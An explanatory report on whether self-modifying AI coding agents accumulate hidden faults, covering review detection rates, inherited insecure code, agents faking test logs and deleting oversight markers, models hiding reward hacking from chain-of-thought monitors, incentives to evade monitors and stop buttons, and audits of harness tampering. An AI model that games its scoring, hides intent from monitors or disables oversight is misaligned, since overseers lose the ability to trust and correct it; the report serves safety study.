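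Human review adds little when people cannot read all the code. In the worked example with two identical AI reviewers, 50 faults escape. A person who read a random fifth of the code and caught three-quarters of the faults in it would find about 7 or 8 of them. The result would be much better if the person could focus on the riskiest code, such as permission checks and the parts of a harness that record what the agent does.

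Human judgement also varies. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. Before Qi and colleagues published their audit, other researchers had asked developers to work with some of GenProg's patches to see how easy they were to maintain. Qi and colleagues saw no indication that any of these developers had noticed that the patches were wrong. The developers were answering questions about maintenance rather than looking for errors, and busy reviewers are often not looking for errors either.

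### What AI reviewers find

Defenders of AI review reply that it catches many faults that people and their tests have missed. In Wang and colleagues' audit of SWE-bench patches, GPT-4o mini, a small model even in 2025, wrote extra tests that helped to expose wrong patches that had passed all the developers' tests. AI can also examine far more code than people can. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) used random test inputs and audits by agents to search for defects in two compilers, programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. Coding agents had written both compilers entirely. Other agents then repaired every defect the search found, but the number it missed is unknown.

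Models also notice faults in their own code when asked to check it. Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in the insecure code they had just written. On average, the agents identified the security fault in 69.9% of cases. A separate review step is therefore worth having even when the same model writes and reviews the code, but in this experiment it would have missed almost a third of the faults.

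Reported detection rates vary widely with the kind of code and the kind of fault. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve current models reviewed correct and faulty versions of hardware designs, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs. But Salesforce's *VIBEPASS* reports that models with near-perfect scores for writing code struggle to find and fix subtle bugs.

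The models that caught nearly every faulty hardware design also rejected 2% to 59% of the correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) likewise found that models often judge correct code to be wrong. A reviewer with permission to edit can then break working code, so *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) counts the errors that reviewers introduce separately from the ones they fix.

False alarms matter less for a self-modifying system than for a team of people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed changes are faulty, and a strict reviewer misses 3.5% of faulty changes and rejects 30% of sound ones. It rejects about 48 faulty changes and 285 sound ones, and only about 2 of the 667 changes it accepts are faulty. A team would have to examine more than 300 rejections to find out which were justified, but a self-modifying system can discard them all and propose other changes.

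This works only if the system discards what the reviewer rejects. If it rewords a rejected change and resubmits it until it passes, each attempt gives the fault another chance to get through. If the reviewer has a 3.5% chance of missing the fault in each version, independently of the other versions, a faulty change has about a 51% chance of being approved at least once in 20 attempts.

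## Do undetected faults persist and accumulate?

Each time a system modifies itself, a fault may slip past tests and reviewers. If each change has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious error, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 changes cause none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The Ouroboros agent Hope has already made more than 1,000 changes. To have a 95% chance of avoiding any serious error over that many changes, a system would need to reduce the risk to about 0.005% per change. Yudkowsky bases his case for proof on the same arithmetic.

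This calculation counts all the errors a system makes, including those it later removes. Later changes may repair a fault or happen to delete the code that contains it, so the number of faults that remain also depends on how fast the system removes them.

### A stock of faults

Suppose each iteration adds an average of a new faults and removes a share r of the existing ones. If F is the number of faults after an iteration, the number after the next one is

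(1 − r) × F + a

If the system starts with no faults, the number of faults after t iterations is (a/r) × (1 − (1 − r)ᵗ), which levels off at a/r. The table uses an assumed rate of 0.2 new faults per iteration, or one every five.

| Share of faults removed each iteration | After 10 iterations | After 80 iterations | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
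| 1% | 1.9 | 11 | 20 |
| None | 2.0 | 16 | No limit |

The system makes new faults at the same rate in every row, so the rows differ only because of how fast it removes them. These differences take time to appear. After 10 iterations, a system that removes 1% of its faults each time looks almost the same as one that removes none, and most published experiments with self-modifying agents are not much longer than that. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 iterations, but they produced a branching family of variants, so the best agent had far fewer than 80 ancestors.

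Removal rates also differ between faults. Suppose three-quarters of new faults are conspicuous, and the system removes half of those in each iteration. The other quarter never cause a visible failure, and the system removes none of them. After 80 iterations, it will have about 0.3 conspicuous faults and 4 hidden ones, so more than 90% of the remaining faults will be hidden.

### What selection removes

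Selection by test scores can remove a fault only if the fault lowers the score. A fault that doesn't affect the score persists or disappears by chance, and selection spreads a fault that raises the score.

Even a fault that lowers the score may survive for a long time. For example, suppose two Darwin Gödel Machine variants have equal numbers of children, but one solves 50% of tasks and the other solves 49.5% because of a fault that spoils one task in 200. The faulty variant is only 2.5% less likely to become the next parent under the machine's selection formula. The difference in their scores would often be smaller than the noise.

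To remove a fault, selection also needs a variant without it. If the fault entered the code early and every surviving variant inherited it, choosing among them cannot remove it. Someone or something has to change the faulty code, which can happen by accident, as when random edits removed planted bugs from eight of the eleven programs that Schulte and colleagues tested.

The best data on how long faults last come from ordinary software, where people work alongside the AI. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,600 changes that AI coding assistants had made to more than 6,000 public projects. Automated scanners found 484,366 issues introduced by these changes, and 22.7% of the tracked issues were still in the latest version of the project. In one case, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined it, which caused a crash. A maintainer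 fixed the fault three weeks later.

Most of these issues went away, although some may have disappeared only because somebody rewrote the code around them. The figure is weak evidence about hidden faults, because the study included only issues that the scanners could find. Of those, 89.3% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it wrong. A fault that no scanner recognises would probably last longer.

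The rates may get worse as a system grows. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) had agents repeatedly extend their own earlier code. The average number of functions with at least ten independent paths through them rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the structure of the code deteriorated in 77% of runs. One program's main function, written by Claude Opus 4.7, grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds. Faults are harder to find in code like that, which lowers the removal rate.

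New faults may also become more frequent as edits accumulate. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that edits accepted in different rounds can interact to cause a failure. Ten edits form 45 pairs that could interact, and 80 edits form 3,160. Most pairs will not interact, but testing each edit only once, when the system adopts it, cannot reveal conflicts with later edits.

### When a rational agent would harm itself

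Theorists have asked whether a goal-directed system would avoid damaging itself if it chose its changes well enough. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied an agent that chooses, at every step, both an action in the world and the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it will follow at the next step. A utility function scores how well things are going, and the agent maximises the expected total score. The outcome depends on how the agent evaluates possible futures.

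| How the agent evaluates the future | Result |
|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have then | It changes its goal to one that is trivially easy to satisfy |
| By its present utility function, but ignoring how a change will affect its later actions | It is indifferent to changes and may damage itself by accident |
| By its present utility function, taking those effects into account | It makes only harmless changes |

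Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum forever. An agent of the first kind makes the change and stops caring about chess. An agent that takes the effects of the change into account leaves its utility function alone, because that function rewards winning and its future self would lose games.

For this last kind of agent, they prove that every later policy will do exactly as well by the original utility function as the original policy would have done in the same situation. The proof assumes that the agent always takes the best available action according to its beliefs, and that it knows which actions will modify it and how. It also assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about the world depend on the modifications.

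No existing coding agent comes close to meeting these conditions. An agent that installs a faulty editing tool without foreseeing how the tool will affect its next change is more like the one that ignores such effects. The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. A later policy could behave badly in other situations, and a person who overrode the agent might put it in one of them. If the original utility function was wrong, the agent would resist attempts to correct it.

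*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxed the assumption of perfect choice. Its agent is an ε-optimiser, meaning the total value it expects from its choice is at most ε below the best possible. The agent also discounts the future, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose that at step t the agent has changed itself for the worse and will lose an amount δ of future value from then on. At the start, that loss counted for only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ. An ε-optimiser can accept any plan whose discounted loss is at most ε, so the loss at step t can be as large as

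δ = ε / γᵗ⁻¹

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ), at which point the agent has lost everything. Take γ = 0.9, which makes the maximum 10, and let ε be 0.01, or a thousandth of that. After 22 steps the agent could be losing 1% of all attainable value, after 44 steps 10%, and after 66 steps all of it. With γ = 0.99 and an initial error of the same relative size, total loss would take about 690 steps.

The growth comes from discounting. An agent that cares little about the distant future loses little by its own measure when it makes a change that will ruin that future. Mistaken knowledge doesn't cause this growth. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs.

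Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case and do not predict that real agents will deteriorate this way. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that rewards at each step are bounded, and that the agent runs indefinitely. The most important assumption for control is that people never correct it. Their result is therefore a good reason not to rely on an agent's near-perfect judgement to keep it sound, but it does not cover systems that people inspect and repair.

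### A fault that survives clean source code

Inspection can also fail if the fault is somewhere the inspector does not look. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the classic example in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), using the compiler for the programming language C. This compiler was itself written in C, so an existing copy had to translate the source code of each new version into machine code.

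Thompson began with a harmless case. To add a new symbol to a compiler, a programmer first writes the symbol's numerical code, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The programmer can then remove the number from the source entirely and define the symbol in terms of itself, because the compiled program already contains the number and copies it into every later version.

A fault can be inherited the same way. Thompson altered the compiler to insert a secret password into the Unix login program, and to reinsert both alterations whenever it compiled a new compiler. Once the altered version was in use, Thompson could restore the original source code, so anyone who read it would find nothing wrong. Recompiling that source would not remove the fault. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

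Thompson planted this fault deliberately, and an accidental one would be very unlikely to copy itself so reliably. But self-modifying agents have the same circular structure, since each version writes the next.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether such agents could pick up a fault from a bad benchmark and pass it on. The fault was skipping the check that a program has reached the real website and not an impostor, and code could pass the benchmark's tests only by skipping it. Roesner and Kohno let three systems improve themselves on this benchmark, then gave the resulting agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, in which there was no reason to skip the check.

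| System | Foundation model | Runs | Insecure solutions in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 30 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 0 of 30 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 30 of 30 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 30 of 30 |
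| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 30 of 30 |

In the eight runs on a matching benchmark without the flaw, no agent wrote an insecure solution. The faulty agents also skipped the check in programs where connecting to a website was incidental, such as one that looks up a city's coordinates. Between 10 and 15 out of 15 such solutions were insecure, depending on the agent and the wording of the task, and the programs otherwise worked.

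Roesner and Kohno had to change the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions before it became faulty, but the other two systems needed no such change. The machine's original prompt, written to prevent overfitting, discourages changes that suit only one benchmark. In early trials that prompt never led to a tool that would carry the fault, so it seems to have protected the system by accident.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent has a committee of three AI reviewers that examines every proposed change, and the committee approved the insecure instructions. In the runs with Qwen, the reviewers objected to the change's complexity and how it was tested, but not to its effect on security. In the run with Claude, the agent pointed out that the instruction was bad security practice and proposed limiting it, but the committee asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed as it was. When Roesner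 and Kohno added a security reviewer, it approved the change in the first generation and rejected it in the second, after which the agent's solutions were secure.

They then took one faulty agent from each system and let it improve itself for another 4 to 10 generations on different benchmarks. The table gives the number of insecure solutions out of 30 afterwards.

| Benchmark used for further self-modification | Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
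|---|---|---|---|
| The flawed one again | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The same tasks without the flaw | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| One designed to penalise this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

This is what the stock model predicts for a fault that does not affect the score. Secure and insecure code both passed the benchmark without the flaw, so nothing favoured a repair. The general security benchmark included a task for this kind of fault, but the task's wording often failed to trigger the faulty behaviour, and success on it did not carry over to the ordinary tasks.

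Only the benchmark aimed at this fault worked, and designing it required already knowing about the fault. Even with that benchmark, only Hyperagents deleted the faulty instruction. The Self-Improving Coding Agent kept a milder version of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a secure tool but kept the insecure one and sometimes still used it.

The evidence comes from one or two runs per setting, and only one for each result in the last table. The 30 solutions in a run show how consistently one agent behaves, but not how often another run would produce such an agent. A second fault, skipping a check for forged data, was spread less evenly across the agents, which introduced it in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 solutions, respectively.

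Every task in the flawed benchmarks also encouraged the fault, and it is unknown whether a few such tasks among thousands of sound ones would have the same effect. A person or an ordinary security scanner could easily have found the fault by examining the agents' code. It persisted because the self-modification process included no check for it.

### Deterioration without an attacker

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful changes that nobody had planted. They call self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution", and they found it in every kind of self-modification they tested.

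In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and saved summaries of the strategies it had used. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before the three rounds, and 54.4% afterward with the saved strategies in its instructions. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The benchmark score did not show this change because it measured only whether the agent fixed bugs.

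Another agent improved its workflow over 20 iterations on programming exercises, and its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow made three attempts and combined them into an answer. It tended to prefer the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous. A reviewer checking the code for faults would probably have approved it, because the workflow looked harmless.

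Shao and colleagues also tested agents that write tools and reuse them. Each of eight models first did a harmless task that might lead it to create a tool, then a similar task where security mattered. On average, the models acted unsafely in 65.5% of the 25 cases. In about half of the unsafe cases the tool was insecure, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. Each case targeted a known type of vulnerability, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower.

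When models trained themselves, their resistance to harmful requests declined gradually over 200 steps, as it would if small faults were accumulating. By contrast, a simulated customer-service agent with a memory behaved safely for about 50 rounds and then suddenly got worse. It had given one customer an unjustified refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Anyone who checks such an agent only occasionally, and assumes it changes smoothly between checks, would miss a sudden decline like this.

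Simple remedies recovered only part of the loss. Telling the coding agent to treat its saved strategies as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's score on a safety test from 59.5% to 62.75%.

### Repair during self-modification

Self-modification also removes faults, sometimes very quickly. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, four models each started with a 49-line harness and rewrote it after reading the complete records of 60 runs. The original harness had an obvious weakness. If a command printed too much text, the next request to the model exceeded the size limit and the run crashed. All four models fixed this in the first iteration.

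After five iterations, the share of runs that ended in an error fell from 4–7% to about 2% or less. On benchmarks that GPT-5.6 Sol had not used during self-modification, the share fell from 15% to zero. On one of these benchmarks, the original harness had crashed on 65 tasks because of overlong output, and the new harness solved 57 of them. Later, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness timed out on 22 of 34 tasks involving images or video. Two more iterations eliminated these timeouts.

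Crashes and timeouts are easy to notice, and the logs usually show their cause. The share of runs that ended normally with a wrong answer did not fall in the same way. For the three models whose scores improved, this share stayed about the same or rose, partly because runs that used to crash now finished with a wrong answer.

Repairs also introduced new faults. To keep long conversations within the size limit, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness deleted older messages, and in simulated banking tasks it sometimes deleted the customer's request. GPT-5.6 Luna made a similar change, and its runs became longer because it was losing information it needed. It attributed the longer runs to repeated useless attempts and deleted even more. Over three iterations, it reduced the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Timeouts rose from 6% to 31% of runs, and its average score ended 9.2 points below that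 of the original harness.

In the stock model, every repair reduces the number of faults. Luna's repairs made an existing fault worse, so more iterations did more damage. The system adopted any new version that ran, without comparing its score with the old version's. A comparison would probably have caught a loss that large, but it might have missed a narrower one. For example, in its last update, GPT-5.6 Sol added a rule that made one category of tasks impossible, and its score on that benchmark fell from 47 to 38. The update had included a sample of older tasks to guard against such damage, but the sample happened to contain none from that category.

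### Limiting the damage from each change

Designers can ask for evidence that a repair works before adopting it. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a procedure that retries the failed cases with each proposed repair and keeps the repair only if it fixes a large enough share of them. This would reject repairs based on a wrong diagnosis, but retrying the failed cases cannot detect whether a repair breaks something that used to work.

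Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose a rule that covers both. Let Z be the share of tasks on which the current agent fails, L the improvement in the overall score that comes from those tasks, and δ the largest average change allowed on the tasks it already handles. The overall gain is then at least

L − (1 − Z) × δ

Cai and colleagues' rule accepts a change only if the smallest net gain it could produce stays above zero after allowing for measurement error. Suppose an agent fails on 40% of tasks, and a change adds 5 points to its overall score by fixing some of them. If average performance on the other 60% may shift by up to 3 points, this shift could lower the overall score by at most 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points, so the net gain is at least 3.2 points.

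They prove that the guaranteed gains add up over many changes, provided that the risks of wrongly accepting each change sum to no more than a fixed limit. For a total risk of 5% over 80 changes, each change could have a risk of about 0.06%. By standard statistical bounds, that requires roughly two and a half times as many test tasks per change as a 5% risk for each change would. The system also needs fresh measurements after every change it adopts, so the total amount of testing can still be large.

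The rule becomes harder to satisfy as the agent improves. If the agent fails on only 3% of tasks, a change can add at most 3 points, but the rule assumes the change loses the maximum allowed elsewhere, which is 2.9 points, so almost no change could pass. For that stage, Cai and colleagues suggest measuring each change's actual losses instead, but the smaller the differences, the more tests it takes to measure them reliably.

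A rule of this kind would probably have stopped Luna's decline. It is much less effective against rare faults, because it protects the average score, and a fault that causes a disaster once in a million tasks barely changes the average. It also relies on the scoring being correct. On Roesner and Kohno's flawed benchmark, skipping the security check reliably raised the score, so the change would have been allowed under the rule.

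## Can a fault disable the oversight itself?

Most faults in a self-modifying system affect the work it does, so tests, logs and reviewers have some chance of exposing them. Faults in the code that evaluates, records, monitors or stops the system are harder to notice, because the system keeps working, its score may not fall, and the code that would reveal the problem is broken.

Suppose the bug-repairing agent rewrites the part of its harness that runs a project's tests. The new code reasonably ends any test run that takes longer than five minutes, but it records zero failures for that run. The agent appears to have improved because its log contains fewer failures, although it repairs only as many bugs as before.

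A monitor that has stopped working is easy to mistake for one that has detected no problems. The code that shuts the system down runs only when someone uses it, so it can be broken for months, and people may not find out until they need it.

Faults like these also make other faults less likely to be removed. In the earlier example, a system that gains 0.2 faults per iteration and removes 10% of its existing ones levels off at about two. If, after 40 iterations, a fault in the monitoring code cuts the removal rate to 1%, the system will contain about eight faults by iteration 80. But the number of faults it finds per iteration drops by 90% as soon as the monitoring breaks, so anyone who judged the system by that number would think it had improved.

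### A reward with the wrong sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, describes training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. A reorganisation of the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write text that would get low ratings. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a penalty for straying from natural language, so the text stayed fluent. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else.

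The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only after training had finished. The raters could see that the text was bad, but the model was being trained to produce text that got low ratings, so their corrections made it worse. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord that any worker in Toyota's factories can pull to stop the production line.

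People wrote this bug, and the model did not modify its own code. A self-modifying system could make the same mistake if it were allowed to edit the code that turns test results into a score.

### Faked logs and missing markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine damaged its own oversight. In some runs, the agent's foundation model wrote a fake log showing that all of a program's tests had passed, although the agent had never run them. Sakana AI explains that the model then read the fake log as part of its input, so the agent treated its untested changes as tested.

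To get the system to fix this problem, the researchers added markers to its use of tools, wrote a scoring function that relied on the markers to detect invented tool use, and had the system try to raise that score. In many cases it proposed real fixes, but in others it deleted the markers against its instructions, and one variant that did so got a perfect score. The researchers caught this from the record of changes in the archive, which the agents cannot rewrite.

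Neither the fake log nor the deleted markers are good evidence that the system was trying to avoid correction. The fake log misled the agent as well as the researchers, which suggests it was an error rather than a plan. Deleting the markers was reward hacking, because it raised the score without solving the problem.

### Accident, reward hacking or interference

Deliberate interference would mean that a system disables oversight because it might lead people to stop or change the system. The damaged code could look identical to code damaged by accident or reward hacking, so reading it may not reveal the cause. Researchers can learn more by changing the conditions and running the system again.

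| What researchers do | Accidental fault | Reward hacking | Deliberate interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the faulty change from raising the score | Appears about as often | Becomes rarer | May still appear |
| Lead the system to believe that nobody is watching | Makes no difference | May become more common if the system expects weaker scoring | Changes with the chance of being caught |
| Examine what the fault conceals | No particular pattern | Mostly results that would lower the score | Mostly evidence that would prompt people to intervene |
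| Ask the system to repair it | Tries to repair it | Repairs it if the score does not suffer | Repairs it only in appearance, or damages another safeguard |

These predictions follow from the definitions, and a real case may not fit neatly into one column. For example, a fault that begins as an accident can spread because it raises the score. A capable model may also recognise the experiment and behave as if people were watching, whatever the researchers tell it.

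In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of the safety lab Apollo Research doubts that recent incidents come from models with hidden long-term plans. Schoen thinks current models mostly seek reward or try to please whatever is grading them. But a model with a long-term objective could behave the same way in a test, and Schoen expects this ambiguity to become a central problem as companies train models on much longer tasks.

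### What a goal-directed system has reason to protect

The concern about deliberate interference comes largely from Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-directed system would try to preserve its goals, for the same reason that Everitt and colleagues' chess-playing agent leaves its utility function alone. He expected this tendency to appear unless designers counteracted it, but he allowed exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goal to make a threat credible.

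OpenAI's model could not interfere with its own correction or oversight, but an agent of this kind would have had a reason to stop the researchers from correcting the sign of even a reversed reward. It would also have had a reason to leave a broken monitor unrepaired and unreported.

According to *Corrigibility* (Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a corrigible agent should let people alter it or switch it off, and should not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure breaks, the agent should repair it or at least tell people. It should also build only successors that people can correct in the same way.

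They found that an agent can accept correction without having any reason to pass this willingness on. Suppose an agent has to choose an action, such as the design of its successor, before it knows whether people will press a stop button. Let p be the chance that they press it, N the utility the agent expects from normal work if they do not, and S the utility it expects from shutting down if they do. The value of the action is

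(1 − p) × N + p × S

If N is larger than S, the agent gains by making a press less likely, for instance by hiding the button. If S is larger, it gains by provoking a press. Stuart Armstrong proposed compensating the agent with an extra N − S whenever people press the button, which changes the value to

(1 − p) × N + p × (S + N − S) = N

The chance of a press has dropped out, so the agent has no reason to prevent or provoke one. But S, the only term that depended on whether the shutdown would work, has dropped out too. If a successor would do 99.9 units of useful work with a working stop control and 100 without one, the agent would build the successor without one. If the two were equally productive, the agent would have no reason to prefer either, and no reason to repair a broken stop control if repairs took any effort.

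Soares and colleagues knew of no proposal that met all their requirements. Their result concerns perfect utility maximisers, which the coding agents of 2026 are not, but selecting variants by test score leaves a similar gap. If no benchmark task includes a person who presses stop, a variant with a broken stop control scores as well as one with a working control, and may score slightly better if checking for the stop signal takes time. Designers can put the stop control out of the system's reach, and they can also close this gap by rejecting any variant that cannot be stopped.

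### When training hides the evidence

A model's written reasoning is often the best evidence of why it did something. Current models usually reason in text, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they act. According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a second model can read the CoT and detect exploits such as subverting the tests in a coding task. When OpenAI penalised models for "bad thoughts" in the CoT, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent.

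Google later made a mistake that had a similar effect. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning over the course of training, but signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

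If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned 80 of them, down from 89, and left 46 unmentioned, up from 11. A monitor that relied on the model's reasoning would therefore have reported about 10% fewer hacks, even though the actual number had risen by 26%.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from only two runs.

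Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these results and adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark for measuring the ability did not yet exist.

Anthropic disclosed a similar error in its *Alignment Risk Update* in April 2026. Its models learn partly by attempting tasks and receiving rewards from scoring code. A technical error let this code read the chain of thought in about 8% of the attempts used to train Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected tasks on graphical computer screens, office work and a few tasks in science and mathematics, and it had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. The company judged that this and other errors in its processes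 posed no significant safety risk at the model's level of ability, but that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, considered this a failure of process. They point out that Anthropic had already found a separate error of the same type in Opus 4.6. They estimate that someone could have noticed the larger error with a few hours of work, for example by inspecting 100 random samples of what the scoring code received. If the error affected 8% of attempts, 100 random samples would miss it only about once in 4,000 tries. The same inspection would almost certainly have missed the earlier error, which affected less than 0.01% of samples.

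Redwood Research contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI, which seemed to have avoided such errors. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made one too. It had built a program to detect this kind of exposure and, on scanning earlier training runs, found that some of its grader models had been able to read chains of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader graded 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found that reading the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the grader's scores, and its measure of how well people could monitor the model stayed fairly constant.

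Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts that the damage was probably small, but describes a way the measurements could have missed it. Suppose the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalized it only in those cases. That would be just 15 in a million of all attempts, but over a very large training run the model could have learned to stop mentioning the goal. The rest of its reasoning and the monitoring score would have stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed concerning statements of this kind at around 3%.

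Effects like these can outlast the model they began in. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from earlier ones, which learned from still earlier ones. This chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A habit of leaving things out could therefore pass to later models even after Anthropic had corrected the scoring code, much as Thompson's altered compiler passed on its changes after the source code was clean.

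A penalty can also weaken a monitor that looks only at actions. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. Suppose a violation gains the agent g in reward, the monitor detects it with probability q, and the penalty is c. Breaking the rule then raises the agent's expected reward whenever g is greater than q × c.

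Suppose an agent commits 50 conspicuous violations, which the monitor catches 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which it catches 10% of the time. The monitor raises about 50 alarms. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for each violation and a penalty of 3 each time it is caught, its average net reward is −1.7 for a conspicuous violation and 0.7 for a subtle one. If training replaces all the conspicuous violations with subtle ones, the agent still commits 100 violations, but the monitor raises only about 10 alarms.

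Baum concludes that further training can make such a system less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. A better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive to evade it. Baum argues from incentives and does not measure how often real training has this result.

Monitoring of deployed agents can also have gaps. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several in the system OpenAI had been using in July. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it has patched all the gaps that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim.

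### An audit of harness tampering

The errors at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were in training code. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines whether the changes agents make to their own harnesses damage oversight. It defines harness tampering by an edit's effect on the harness and gives each case two labels.

One label records the function that the edit damages. It can be running a variant, evaluating it, selecting variants, recording results, or passing information on to later iterations. The other label records which of seven obligations the edit breaks:

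- A measurement must support the conclusion that people draw from it.
- A record must match what happened.
- A computation or decision must follow its required procedure.
- An action must stay within the agent's permissions.
- Protected files must remain intact.
- A result must carry the right source and version.
- A required set, such as a list of tests, must be complete.

For example, two lines of code that replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before saving it would corrupt the record and violate the requirement that records match what happened.

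Wang and colleagues needed examples with known answers to test how well AI models could find such edits. They took real changes from three systems and had GPT-5.6 Sol write pairs of extra edits to insert into them. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one broke an obligation. Because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both, an auditor couldn't succeed just by recognising its style.

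When the auditor was given the lines to judge, Claude Opus 5 did best, with 90.4% of its judgements correct. Finding the tampered lines in a whole change was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of them but also flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits. GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones, at about 3% of Sol's cost. Even the strongest auditors were right about the damaged function in only about half of cases. A specially trained small Qwen model found 83.4% of the tampered edits, but this was of little use because it also flagged 81.2% of the harmless ones.

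Wang and colleagues then used Luna to audit published runs of five systems. Two of these, ADAS and AFlow, search for better agent designs and workflows. A third, ScientistOne, does automated research. It does not rewrite its own harness, but its agents can change the files and settings they work with.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings still present in the final best agent |
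|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. The insecure code in Roesner and Kohno's experiments also persisted. In Hyperagents, 59% of the findings were in evaluation, while the largest share in the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30%, was in recording.

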